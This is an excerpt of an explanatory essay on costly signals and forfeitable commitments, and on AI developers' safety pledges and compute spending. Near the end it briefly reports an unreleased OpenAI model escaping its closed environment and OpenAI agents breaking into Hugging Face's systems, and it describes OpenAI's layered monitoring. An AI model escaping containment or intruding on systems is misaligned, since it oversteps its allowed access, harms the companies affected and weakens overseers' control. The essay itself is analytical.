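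Anthropic's shareholders therefore lose nothing until the fund gives shares, or money from selling them, to outsiders. By late November the company had announced no timetable for this giving, according to Canelakes. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement reflected an intention to act in the future more than an act now.

The cost will probably fall mostly on people who owned shares before the offering, including founders, employees and early investors. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said that announcing the fund beforehand helped investors know what they were buying. If investors expected the fund to give away 5% of the company, they would have paid about 5% less for their shares.

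The headline value can overstate the sacrifice when the market is too optimistic. Suppose the shares trade at $120 each, but the company's future earnings justify only $80. The fund's shares would have a headline value of about $102 billion, but shareholders who meant to keep their stock would give up earnings worth about $68 billion. Shareholders who would otherwise have sold at $120 would give up the full market price. Nobody knows what share price Anthropic's future earnings justify, and it could be above or below the market price.

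The fund might also be unable to sell at the quoted price. It holds almost as many shares as Anthropic and its founders sold in the whole offering. Most other shareholders could not sell at first either. According to Ali, employees and other insiders could sell about 316 million shares from the first day of trading. Those shares and the 980 million from the offering make up only about 7% of the fully diluted total, so a fairly small group of optimists could have set the price for every share.

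**The promise of more shares** depends even more on sentiment. Canelakes cites a report that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first threshold at $124.50. The stock briefly reached $125.25 in overnight trading after the close on 3 December, then fell back. Anthropic had not yet published its thresholds, and the board does not have to add shares when the company reaches one. If the board did add them, a shareholder whose stake had grown from $100 to $150 would give up $3 of the $50 gain. If the price had fallen, the shareholder would give up nothing extra. The additional gift would therefore come only when shareholders could most easily afford it, and optimism could be enough to lift the price to the threshold.

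Anthropic's co-founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company describes these pledges in its filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so for now they are closer to cheap talk than to a payment. Most of the founders' shares are also locked up for up to a year, and nobody knows what they will be worth by then.

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a third scheme, in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity. It adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff. If one of them pledges $1,000 of stock, $4,000 goes to charity, and the company's shareholders bear the other $3,000. Canelakes cites an estimate that staff have pledged about $23 billion, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95.

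A pledge in dollars, by contrast, stays the same size when the market falls but takes up a larger share of what the giver owns. One example is the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has committed to grants. Elon Musk's pledge of one SpaceX share to every child in America is like Anthropic's, because its value will rise and fall with the stock. The National put that value at about $10.7 billion at the market price. Observers could compare such pledges by expressing each one as a share of what the giver owns, which would remove most of the effect of sentiment.

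Even a large sacrifice would be little direct evidence of Anthropic's safety investment. The company says its safety research takes place inside the business, and the fund exists for other purposes. A careless developer that gave away 5% of its shares would lose 5%, just as a careful one would. The pledge could distinguish them only if the careful developer gained more from being believed or cared more about the people the fund would help. Donations on eBay were associated with fewer complaints from buyers, but a partner organisation collected that money automatically. Anthropic controls its fund and, as of late November, had not published the rules that will govern it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the gift the company could redirect to its own purposes. Redirecting money would reduce the gift's net cost, just as resale value does.

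## Commitments that are forfeited when a promise is broken

Honest and dishonest senders both pay for signals such as an advertising campaign or a diamond ring. A sender loses a *forfeit* only if someone finds that he has broken a promise, so it is a smaller burden for an honest sender.

### Paying now or paying on default

Kirmani and Rao (2000), in *No Pain, No Gain*, sorted firms' signals of quality by when the firm loses money. A firm pays for a *default-independent* signal, such as advertising, whether its claim is true or false, but pays for a *default-contingent* signal, such as a warranty, only if the claim turns out to be false.

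| When the firm loses money | Examples |
|---|---|
| Up front, before any sale | Advertising, building a brand name |
| Up front, as it makes each sale | Low introductory prices, coupons, fees to shops for shelf space |
| On default, through lost revenue | High prices |
| On default, through extra costs | Warranties, money-back guarantees |

In the worked example with firms, buyers' trust was worth 100 to any firm, and a good firm had to spend 50 to keep bad firms from copying it. Suppose a firm could instead promise to pay 100 if its product proved bad, and buyers always found out. A bad firm would gain nothing by making the promise, while a good firm would keep the full 100.

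The up-front signal can still be useful if nobody can check the claim later, but a forfeit has no effect unless a broken promise might be detected. The 50 units separated the firms because each unit cost a bad firm twice as much as a good firm, and that would be true even if buyers never learned the product's quality.

A high price is a less obvious forfeit than a warranty. Suppose 100 careful drinkers will pay $50 a year for a good bottle of wine, and 1,000 bargain hunters will pay $15 for any bottle. Bad wine costs $10 a bottle to make, so its maker can earn $5,000 a year from the bargain hunters. If he charges $50 in the first year, he gives up that year's $5,000 and earns $4,000 from the careful drinkers, who never come back. Good wine costs $20 a bottle to make. Its maker would lose money at $15, but at $50 she earns $3,000 every year from drinkers who return. Charging the high price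 is therefore worthwhile only for the maker of good wine, as long as there are too few careful drinkers to make cheating them once more profitable than selling to the bargain hunters.

Default-contingent signals suit a firm with little cash because the firm risks future earnings instead of spending money today. However, Kirmani and Rao warn that buyers may find these signals less convincing because the firm spends nothing up front. Customers can see that an advertisement was expensive, but they have to work out what a firm would lose by cheating them, and the firm may need to explain it.

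### How large the forfeit must be

Write G for what the sender gains by breaking a promise, p for the chance that someone detects it, and F for the forfeit. A sender who breaks the promise gains G and loses F with probability p, so on average he gains G − p·F. He does better to keep the promise, or at least no worse, if

G ≤ p·F, which means F ≥ G/p.

If a company could gain $200 million by breaking a promise and has a 25% chance of being caught, the forfeit must be at least $800 million to deter it. If the chance is only 5%, the forfeit must be at least $4 billion. Better inspection can therefore greatly reduce the forfeit needed.

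This calculation assumes that the company keeps the $200 million even if it is caught. If it had to return the money, a forfeit of $600 million would be enough at a 25% chance of detection. The calculation also assumes that the loss is immediate. If the company discounts the future at 10% a year and would not pay for five years, an $800 million forfeit is worth only about $500 million today, and it would take a forfeit of about $1.3 billion to have the same effect. The forfeit must also matter to whoever makes the decision, and a manager who expects to leave before anyone discovers the breach may not care what the company loses.

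Inspectors also make mistakes. If f is the chance that they wrongly accuse a company that kept its promise, honesty no longer protects it completely, and the condition becomes

G ≤ (p − f)·F.

If inspectors have a 25% chance of catching a real breach and a 5% chance of making a false accusation, the forfeit must be $1 billion, and an honest company expects to lose $50 million. If the chance of a false accusation is 20% instead, the forfeit must be $4 billion, and an honest company expects to lose $800 million. Honest companies therefore expect to lose little only when inspectors can tell them from dishonest ones.

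### Future profits as a bond

A firm that breaks a promise can forfeit future sales even if no contract specifies a penalty. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assumed that no court would enforce a promise about quality and asked when a firm would keep one anyway. In their model, buyers cannot tell before buying whether a product is better than some minimum standard. If a firm cheats one customer, all the others hear of it and stop buying from the firm.

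Even the threat of losing customers fails if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. Suppose a firm sells 1,000 tins of paint a year. Good paint costs $10 a tin to make, and poor paint that looks the same costs $6. At a price of $10, the firm makes no profit on good paint, however long it sells it, but makes $4,000 by selling poor paint for a year. It loses no future profit if its customers then leave, so it sells poor paint, and customers who understand this will not pay $10.

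Customers can make honesty worthwhile by paying more. If the interest rate is 10% and the firm sells 1,000 tins either way, the lowest price that keeps it honest is $10.40. An honest firm then earns $400 a year, which is worth $4,000 today. A dishonest one earns $4,400 at the end of the first year and nothing afterwards, which is also worth $4,000 today. In general, with c_H and c_L for the costs of good and poor paint and r for the interest rate between one purchase and the next, the price must be at least

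P = c_H + r·(c_H − c_L).

The premium is the interest on what the firm could save by cheating, so it rises if customers buy less often. If they bought paint every five years, the interest between purchases would be about 61%, and the premium would be $2.44 instead of 40 cents.

In Klein and Leffler's own version, a firm that cheats also expands its output to make the most of its last profitable year, so the premium has to be larger. They show that some premium will still deter cheating unless the expansion is very large. At an interest rate of 5%, for example, the firm would have to increase its output by more than 20 times its honest level before no premium could deter it.

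A profitable price normally attracts rivals who undercut it. Here, customers would take a lower price to mean poor paint, so rivals have to compete in other ways, such as putting up expensive signs or fitting out luxurious shops, until the spending absorbs the extra profit. A firm that spent $4,000 on a sign with its name on it would earn $400 a year, an ordinary 10% return. If the firm's customers left, the sign would be worthless to anyone else, and Klein and Leffler compare such assets to collateral.

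The firm has already spent the $4,000 whether or not it cheats, but if it cheats, it loses the $400 a year that it put up the sign to earn. The sign is also useful evidence for customers who do not know what good paint costs to make. A high price alone might mean only that the firm is inefficient, but a firm that buys a useless ornament must expect to sell at a profit for some time. Rasmusen (2001) extends the model to firms whose costs of making good products differ in ways that buyers cannot observe.

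Machinery and buildings can deter cheating as the sign does, provided the firm cannot recover their cost. If it could resell everything at the price it paid, it could cheat its customers, sell its assets and leave with its capital intact. Only the part of the price that it could not recover is at risk. If a company can sell its assets for four fifths of what it paid, it must own $4 billion of assets to put $800 million at risk. With a 5% chance of detection, it would need to put $4 billion at risk, which would require $20 billion of assets. These figures assume that detection would force the company to sell. If it could keep using the assets profitably, it would lose less.

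Firms can choose arrangements that make it harder to recover what they spend on assets. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm that buys a machine instead of renting it by the month may have to sell it at a loss. A franchise chain can lease the land under a restaurant to the franchisee. If he lets standards slip and the chain ends the lease, he loses the fixtures he paid for.

The threat of losing future profits does little to keep a firm honest if it has few future sales to lose. If everyone knew that a firm would close after ten years, it would have no reason to be honest in the tenth. Customers would therefore refuse to pay a premium that year, which would remove the reward for honesty in the ninth, and so on back to the first. The argument does not apply if customers know only that the firm will close at some point, because the firm then always has some chance of further sales. By the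 same reasoning, a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest, since it has more future sales to lose.

The model also assumes that news of cheating reaches everyone and that a firm cannot start again under another name. If customers who have not heard about the cheating keep arriving, or old ones forget it, a dishonest firm can keep selling for longer, so the premium must rise.

### Hostages

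Two parties can also create a forfeit for a particular agreement. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, described this as using hostages to support exchange. He argued that such commitments appear mainly where people make irreversible, specialised investments, which leave them exposed if the other side backs out.

A good hostage is valuable to the giver but not to the holder. Parisi (2017) illustrates this with Williamson's story of a besieged king who must hand over one of his daughters. The king gives the uglier one because the enemy will be less tempted to keep her. But ordinary collateral is usually worth about the same to both sides. If one side can keep an $800 million cash deposit when the other breaks the agreement, it could gain $800 million by claiming a breach. A generous severance package, which protects an employee against unfair dismissal, may similarly tempt her to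 get herself dismissed.

The holder may misjudge what a hostage is worth. In the twelfth century, the English baron John Marshall gave King Stephen his second son, William, as a guarantee that he would surrender, then used the delay to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Friedman concludes in *The Hostage Problem* that Stephen had overestimated the hostage's value. Stephen was also unwilling to carry out the threat, and he spared William. A hostage that the holder will not harm is not forfeited when the promise is broken, however much the giver values it.

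Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, gives an example from employment. An employer is considering expensive training for a new employee, who may then use it to get a better job elsewhere. Suppose that training him is worth $30,000 to the employer and $10,000 to him if he stays. If he leaves, the employer loses $20,000 and he gains $25,000. He would gain an extra $15,000 by leaving, so the employer doesn't train him, and both are worse off than if he were trained and stayed. If he agrees to pay more than $15,000 for quitting early, he will stay and the employer can safely train him. This is the condition above with detection certain, since the employer will know if he quits.

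An employee's agreement to repay his employer if he quits can have three effects. It binds him by making quitting no longer worthwhile. It compensates the employer for some of her loss if he quits anyway. It may also signal that he has no outside offer, since someone who expected one would be less willing to sign. Moving house to live near the job also binds him, and may be just as good a signal, but it pays the employer nothing if he leaves. Compensation is an advantage only if the employer is honest, because a repayment clause that covered more than her loss would give her a reason to drive him out.

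In the simplest version of Raub's model, an employee who intends to stay should be willing to risk any amount, because he will never have to pay. Raub himself points out that this is implausible. In practice, repayment clauses usually cover only part of the cost of training. Even an employee who sincerely promises to stay may have to leave because of illness or a family move. A person who might lose his forfeit through bad luck will keep it small, which also limits how strongly it can bind him.

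### Why warranties fail

A warranty can signal quality because the maker forfeits the cost of repairs if the product breaks down. Suppose repairing a refrigerator costs $200, and 5% of good refrigerators break down during the warranty period, compared with 30% of bad ones. The warranty then costs the maker an average of $10 for a good refrigerator and $60 for a bad one. If buyers will pay $40 more for a refrigerator with a warranty, offering one earns the maker of a good refrigerator $30 and loses the maker of a bad one $20.

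The bad maker's calculation changes if it can avoid paying. If it has an even chance of going bankrupt before customers claim, the warranty costs it $30 on average, and it gains $10 by offering one. The result is the same if it stays in business but successfully disputes half of the claims. In either case, buyers learn nothing from the warranty. A large forfeit has the same weakness, because a company with $300 million cannot lose $800 million, even if it has signed a contract to forfeit that much.

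Kirmani and Rao conclude that a warranty needs something else to enforce it, such as courts or a reputation, while a signal that depends on repeat business enforces itself. Many warranties also cover failures that nobody will prove. For example, few customers count how many hours a light bulb lasts, even if it is guaranteed for 1,000. Klein and Leffler argue that because going to court over a broken promise is expensive, the fear of losing customers may be the cheapest way to make a firm honour its guarantee.

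Buyers can also undermine warranties, because they may take less care of a refrigerator once someone else pays for repairs. If careless use raised the breakdown rate of good refrigerators to 25%, the warranty would cost their maker $50 but bring in only a $40 premium, so the maker would stop offering it. Money-back guarantees have a similar problem when customers copy software and then return it.

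Warranties may be informative only some of the time. Kirmani and Rao cite two studies that found an association between warranties and the reliability of durable goods. But in a 1993 experiment by Kirmani and William Boulding, warranties worked as a signal only for reputable firms. That makes warranties least useful to unknown sellers, who most need to prove their quality.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

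States face a similar choice of signals when they want an opponent to believe a threat. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished *sinking costs*, where a state loses something whatever happens next, from *tying hands*, where it loses something only if it backs down. A leader who threatens war in a televised speech ties her hands if voters would punish her for retreating. The speech does her no harm if she carries out the threat or if nobody challenges her.

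Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, observed that these categories combine two separate questions: whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterwards. The possible combinations of answers give four mechanisms.

| | Paid when signalling | Paid later |
|---|---|---|
| Same cost whatever the sender does | Sunk costs | Installment costs |
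| Cost depends on what the sender does | Reducible costs | Tied-hands costs |

A state that builds a nuclear base to protect an ally pays a sunk cost for construction, then *installment costs* for guarding and maintaining the base over many years. Quek estimates the installment costs at about $260 million a year for one American base in Europe, by dividing the cost of the whole arsenal among its warheads. Installment costs are a weaker signal if the state could stop paying them. It may then need to bind itself to the payments to convince anyone that they will continue.

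*Reducible costs* are costs that the sender incurs in advance and can offset by doing what it said it would do. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy evacuated military families from Guantanamo, which was a nuisance if there was no war but would have reduced casualties if there was one. A refundable deposit is a simpler example. Unlike the resale value of a watch, which the owner can recover whether or not he is honest, a deposit is returned only if the sender keeps its promise.

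A sender who breaks a promise loses as much by forfeiting an $800 million deposit as by paying an $800 million fine. Bankruptcy could protect him from the fine but not from losing the deposit, because somebody else already has the money. However, even an honest sender has to find the cash for a deposit and do without it, which would cost him $40 million a year at an interest rate of 5%.

In December 2017, Quek tested how 1,707 American adults recruited online responded to each mechanism. They all read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person then read about one mechanism, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. For reducible costs, for example, X had paid the cost and would get the same value back if it carried out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely)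 to 6 (very likely).

| Mechanism | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made threats more credible than no cost when it was sunk, tied to backing down, or reducible. When the cost was spread over installments, the difference could be due to chance. A low cost helped only when it was reducible. With the other three mechanisms, threats were rated slightly less credible on average at a cost of 2 than at 0, although these differences could also be due to chance. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, because a determined state would have sent a bigger one.

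The wording may partly explain the advantage of reducible costs. At a cost of 0, all four descriptions mean that X has nothing at stake, yet the average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. Reducible costs started with the lowest rating and so had the most room to rise. At a cost of 10, they were hardly more convincing than tied hands, which is expected because X loses 10 by backing down in both cases. In Quek's 2016 experiment, receivers did not infer resolve from sunk costs, but those costs went no higher than 2, so the sunk-cost ratings here are consistent with that result.

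### The four mechanisms in AI

In 2023, CSET, the Georgetown research centre, applied the four mechanisms to AI. Its examples cover both governments and companies.

| Mechanism | CSET's examples |
|---|---|
| Tying hands | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | Licensing and registration requirements, large investments in testing facilities |
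| Installment costs | Continuing verification of AI systems, tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | More interpretable models, work on AI investment standards, alternative design principles |

The labels describe how each action could work as a signal, but whether it does depends on the details. A public commitment to test models ties a developer's hands only if somebody would notice a skipped test and penalize the developer for it. Under the forfeit condition, a commitment is cheap talk if nobody could detect a breach, however many people heard it. An investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost only to the extent that the developer could not sell them or use them to improve its products. Interpretability research, which helps people understand how models reach their answers, may pay for itself through better products. A careless developer would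 then have a reason to do it too, unless the benefit depends on keeping a promise about safety.

CSET defines a costly signal as one where the sender loses something if it backs down. That fits tied hands well, but a sunk cost is lost either way. A developer that has paid for a testing facility may have shown that it cared about safety at the time, but the payment itself gives it no reason to use the facility next year.

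The brief applies the framework to military AI, to governments' promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights, and to companies' releases of language models, including one that was delayed. It also warns that signals can harm the sender more than intended. By promoting democratic AI, for example, the United States risks offending partners who do not share its values and invites accusations of hypocrisy when it falls short of them. Openness can also be difficult, because the details outsiders need to check a commitment may be private or sensitive for security reasons.

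### Why peaceful intentions are hard to signal

Tying hands leaves an honest sender no worse off, but Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that states can use it much more easily for threats than for reassurance, in which a state tries to show that its intentions are peaceful. A determined leader loses nothing by threatening war in public, but most ways to demonstrate peaceful intentions leave even a peaceful state worse off.

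Cutting the size of an army is the clearest example. Suppose being trusted by a neighbour is worth 40 to any state. By making a large cut, a peaceful state would lose 30 in protection against a third country. A hostile state would lose the same 30, plus 50 for the conquests it could no longer make. Overall, the peaceful state would gain 10 from the cut and the hostile one would lose 40, so only the peaceful state makes it and the neighbour can tell them apart. If the third country becomes more dangerous and the lost protection is worth 45, the peaceful state would lose 5 overall, so it keeps its army. The neighbour can then no longer distinguish it from a hostile state, even though a hostile state would still lose 50 more from the cut.

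A smaller cut does not solve the problem. With a cut a third of the size, the peaceful state would lose 15 and the hostile one about 32. If the neighbour trusted any state that made this cut, both states would make it.

Other reassuring actions have similar drawbacks. A state that buys only defensive weapons may get less security for its money. If defensive weapons give more security for the money, many hostile states will buy them too. Paying for international institutions shows support for them, but a peaceful state may prefer to let a richer one pay. A developer that slows down to reassure one rival may fall behind all the others.

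Audiences are also less useful for enforcing promises of restraint. Voters who dislike an adversary are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint toward it, and Yoder cites experiments in which voters punished broken assurances less than abandoned threats, or not at all. Allies might punish her, but only if they can do without her country's protection. Reassurance also has to last for decades, and a leader who commits herself does little to bind her successors.

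Cooperation is also weaker evidence of a state's intentions when that state is growing stronger. Even a hostile rising state has good reason to cooperate while it is weak, because stronger states could still stop its rise. In the early 2000s, some American observers noted that China's cooperation with international institutions fit both a peaceful China and a hostile one that was waiting until it was stronger. An AI developer that is behind its rivals and depends on the goodwill of regulators has a similar reason to behave well. Its record from that period would be weak evidence of what it would do with a large lead.

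## Safety spending by AI developers as a signal

A regulator who doubts a developer's promises can look at its spending. Most safety investment goes to compute and staff, and some of it leads to published research. Each kind of spending requires the developer to give up something different, and some kinds are easier to copy or reverse than others.

| | What the developer gives up | Could a careless developer copy it? | Can the developer reverse it? |
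|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The revenue or new capabilities the chips would otherwise have produced | Yes, at about the same cost per hour | Yes, for any hours it has not yet used |
| Staff | Salaries, and the other work those people could do | Mostly, though some researchers would refuse to join | Yes, but they may quit and say why |
| Published research | Staff time, compute and any advantage from secrecy | Papers are easy to produce, good ones less so | No |

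An hour of chip time costs careless and careful developers about the same, so safety spending can distinguish them only if they benefit from it differently. A careful developer may value safer models for their own sake, as generous sellers on eBay valued giving. Suppose safety work costs 100, being trusted is worth 60 to any developer, and a careful developer also values the results at 50. The careful developer gains 10 by doing the work, while a careless one would lose 40, so only the careful one has a reason to do it. Observers can use this signal only if they can see how much a developer spent, which can be difficult, as OpenAI's best-known safety pledge shows.

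### The Superalignment pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a new team that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders would be Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, which is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

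Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). Its compute came out of the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, executives routinely refused. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. According to Tech Brew's summary, the New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

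This looks like a broken promise, but the promise's wording makes that hard to establish. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

Suppose a developer has 100 chips when it makes the pledge and doubles its stock every year, reaching 800 in the fourth year. The table shows how many chips it would devote to safety each year under different readings of the pledge. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" suggests a fixed stock, though a casual reader might assume the first reading.

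| Reading of "20%" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all four years' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of its chips at the time | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original chips, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| A twentieth of the original chips, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| Nearly everything in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1.3% |

On the last reading, giving the team 1% in the first year would be consistent with the pledge, because the developer could make up the rest in the fourth year with 17 of its 800 chips, or about 2%. OpenAI's own four years end in July 2027. OpenAI also pledged the compute to "solving the problem" and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done elsewhere in the company, although it announced the 20% and the new team together.

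Probably no one at OpenAI had the last reading in mind. OpenAI refused the team's requests and then dissolved it, which is fairly strong evidence about the company's priorities at the time, whatever the pledge technically allowed. But a sender that can wait until the last minute to keep a promise can hardly break it before then.

The age of the chips matters too. Suppose half of a developer's 100 chips are new, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one. Two old chips are then 2% of the stock but provide only 1% of the processing. Giving them up may be an even smaller sacrifice if the developer can no longer use them to train its best models.

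OpenAI also named no penalty for breaking the pledge, and without a measure, nobody could prove a breach. The people best placed to notice one had a reason to keep quiet, because OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the vested shares of former staff who criticized it. Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about this clause, and that the company had never enforced it and was correcting the paperwork. OpenAI lost some credibility when the story came out, but it had already benefited from the announcement, which was also a recruitment notice.

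Outsiders could check a pledge if it stated a number of hours on a particular kind of chip, the date by which the developer would use them, and what counts as safety work. "At least a million hours a month on our newest chips" sounds less impressive than the 20% OpenAI pledged, but it would have been clear within a month whether OpenAI was keeping it.

### Percentages of different things

Later figures are more precise but still hard to compare. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their compute, how much research AI does and how well people oversee it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026. That figure includes work on alignment, evaluation and interpretability,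 according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic called the estimate conservative and pointed out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. This is a fair point, since a month spent thinking about how a model might deceive its overseers takes hardly any compute, and running a mediocre test a million times takes a lot.

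Even journalists who read the same announcement disagreed about what a second number, 12%, measured. Mint and Business Today took it to be safety's share of the compute used in AI-driven research, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* took it to be AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Only the first reading makes 12% a measure of safety work, and it would mean that safety gets twice its usual share of compute where AI does the research.

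In August 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of 20% figure, saying that its new monitoring adds about 20% to compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The system checks the models' internal activity with detectors that need little compute and passes anything suspicious to more capable AI agents. The figure is relative to the compute used by the monitored work and varies with the task, so Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* warns against reading it as a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers.

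| Figure | What it counts | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% (2023) | Work on superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years, on no stated schedule |
| OpenAI's 1–2% (reported in 2026) | What the Superalignment team received | OpenAI's computing power | The team's lifetime, less than a year |
| Anthropic's 6% (2026) | Alignment, interpretability, evaluation and similar work | Research and development compute | One week |
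| OpenAI's 20% (2026) | Monitoring of models | Compute used by the monitored work | As long as the monitoring runs |

Outsiders mostly lack the facts needed to compare a share of research compute with an overhead on monitored work. If research used 60% of a developer's chips, 6% of its research compute would be 3.6% of the total. If monitored work used 30% of a developer's chips, a 20% overhead would take another 6%. If monitored work used only 5%, the overhead would take 1%, so the developer with the 20% figure could easily be spending less than the one with the 6% figure.

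One week is also a short sample. Testing may surge before a release and fall afterwards, so a company could choose to report a week that made it look good. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and a company trying to look good would probably have reported more than 6%. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Anthropic's figure is far below that, though it is a share of compute rather than of a budget.

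Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI also moved compute to safety in 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment. The blog thezvi quotes Altman as saying that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. "A lot" doesn't specify an amount, so the remark is closer to cheap talk than to a measurement.

If developers normally published the same measure, withholding it would suggest a poor result, just as buyers assumed the worst about cars without a mechanic's report. That inference depends on buyers and sellers agreeing on what counts as better. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for its measurements, so a developer that publishes nothing can still say the figure would be misleading.

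### Chips that go back to other work

Even an accurate figure covers only compute that a developer has already used. If the developer has only promised compute, it can still put the chips to another use and recover most of their cost, just as the buyer of a watch with a high resale value can recover most of its price by selling it.

Suppose a developer announces that it has assigned a $1 billion cluster of chips to safety research, and the chips will last four years. If it moves them to product work after six months, it has given up only an eighth of their working life, worth about $125 million. Someone who remembers only the announcement may think the developer gave up the full $1 billion. Moving the chips is also easier than selling a watch, because the developer doesn't have to find a buyer or accept a dealer's price.

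*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-offering documents describe its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that the company directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. The documents also say that demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's supply. Safety research therefore uses compute that someone else in the company wanted. But the current allocation is weak evidence of how the company will allocate compute next.

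OpenAI has shown how quickly a developer's priorities can change. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that the company's researchers have to apply to senior executives for computing "credits". In December 2025, after Google released a stronger model, Altman declared a "code red" over the need to improve ChatGPT. People close to the company said that researchers working on other things often had their requests turned down or got too little compute to test their ideas. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of OpenAI's compute, but that category is so broad that the two accounts could both be true.

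A developer is most likely to take chips back from safety work when a rival pulls ahead, because the chips are then most valuable elsewhere. Generous safety spending when no rival is pulling ahead is therefore weak evidence of the developer's intentions.

Money given to outsiders is harder to recover. OpenAI has contributed to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent alignment research, through a grant that Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer. But OpenAI also argues that some alignment research needs frontier models and a lot of compute, which independent researchers often cannot get. The spending that is hardest to reverse may therefore not fund the work that only a developer can do. A developer could make its support for this kind of research harder to reverse by giving outside researchers a contractual right to a fixed amount of time on its newest chips, which it could take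 back only by breaking the contract.

### Safety research that pays for itself

Safety work other than interpretability research can also lead to better products. For example, developers use human feedback to train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the same method makes the models better at following ordinary instructions.

In the earlier example, safety work cost 100 and trust was worth 60, so a careless developer did not copy it. Suppose the work now also improves products by 50. The careless developer's net cost falls to 50 and it gains 10 by copying. Write C for what the research costs and k for the fraction that comes back as better products. The net cost is

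N = C(1 − k),

which is the same kind of discount as resale value. If k is one half, observers would have to require more than 120 of spending to deter the careless developer. If k is 0.9, they would have to require more than 600. If the research more than pays for itself, no amount of it separates the two, just as no number of watches did when buyers expected their prices to rise.

The careless developer can also choose the projects with the largest commercial benefit, such as making its chatbot more reliable, and count their cost as safety spending.

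In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared many models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities and found that the two often rose together. A developer could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Gan raises a similar problem with compute. Outsiders may be able to detect large amounts of computing, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and legitimate safety research can advance capabilities.

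Such research is still valuable. If safety work pays for itself, even careless developers will do it, which is good for everyone who uses their models. OpenAI's monitoring is probably an example. Its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and after that even a developer that cared only about its own legal bills would have wanted to watch its agents more closely. The monitoring may make another break-in less likely without revealing much about why OpenAI pays for it.

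Safety work that a purely commercial company would have skipped is evidence of a developer's motives. Such work might include testing for a danger that customers will never notice, or studying a model that the company has no plans to sell. But the developer usually knows much better than observers which of its projects a purely commercial company would have skipped.

### What a fixed share would cost

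A developer might refuse to commit a fixed share of its compute to safety research because nobody knows how much that research will need. Gan's model offers a way to estimate what the developer would give up by making that commitment. The model assumes that a regulator can see and enforce how the developer uses its compute, so it is not a model of signalling.

The developer divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers, which get 50%, 5% and 45% on the reference plan. Over 18 months, its AI systems advance from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts, with a 75% chance that people lose control of AI along the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and describes the results as what that example implies, not as estimates. He also ran the model with a 25% chance of losing control.

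Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger in proportion. In the baseline, the speed of learning relative to the reference plan is

y = ½ + ½·√(s/5%),

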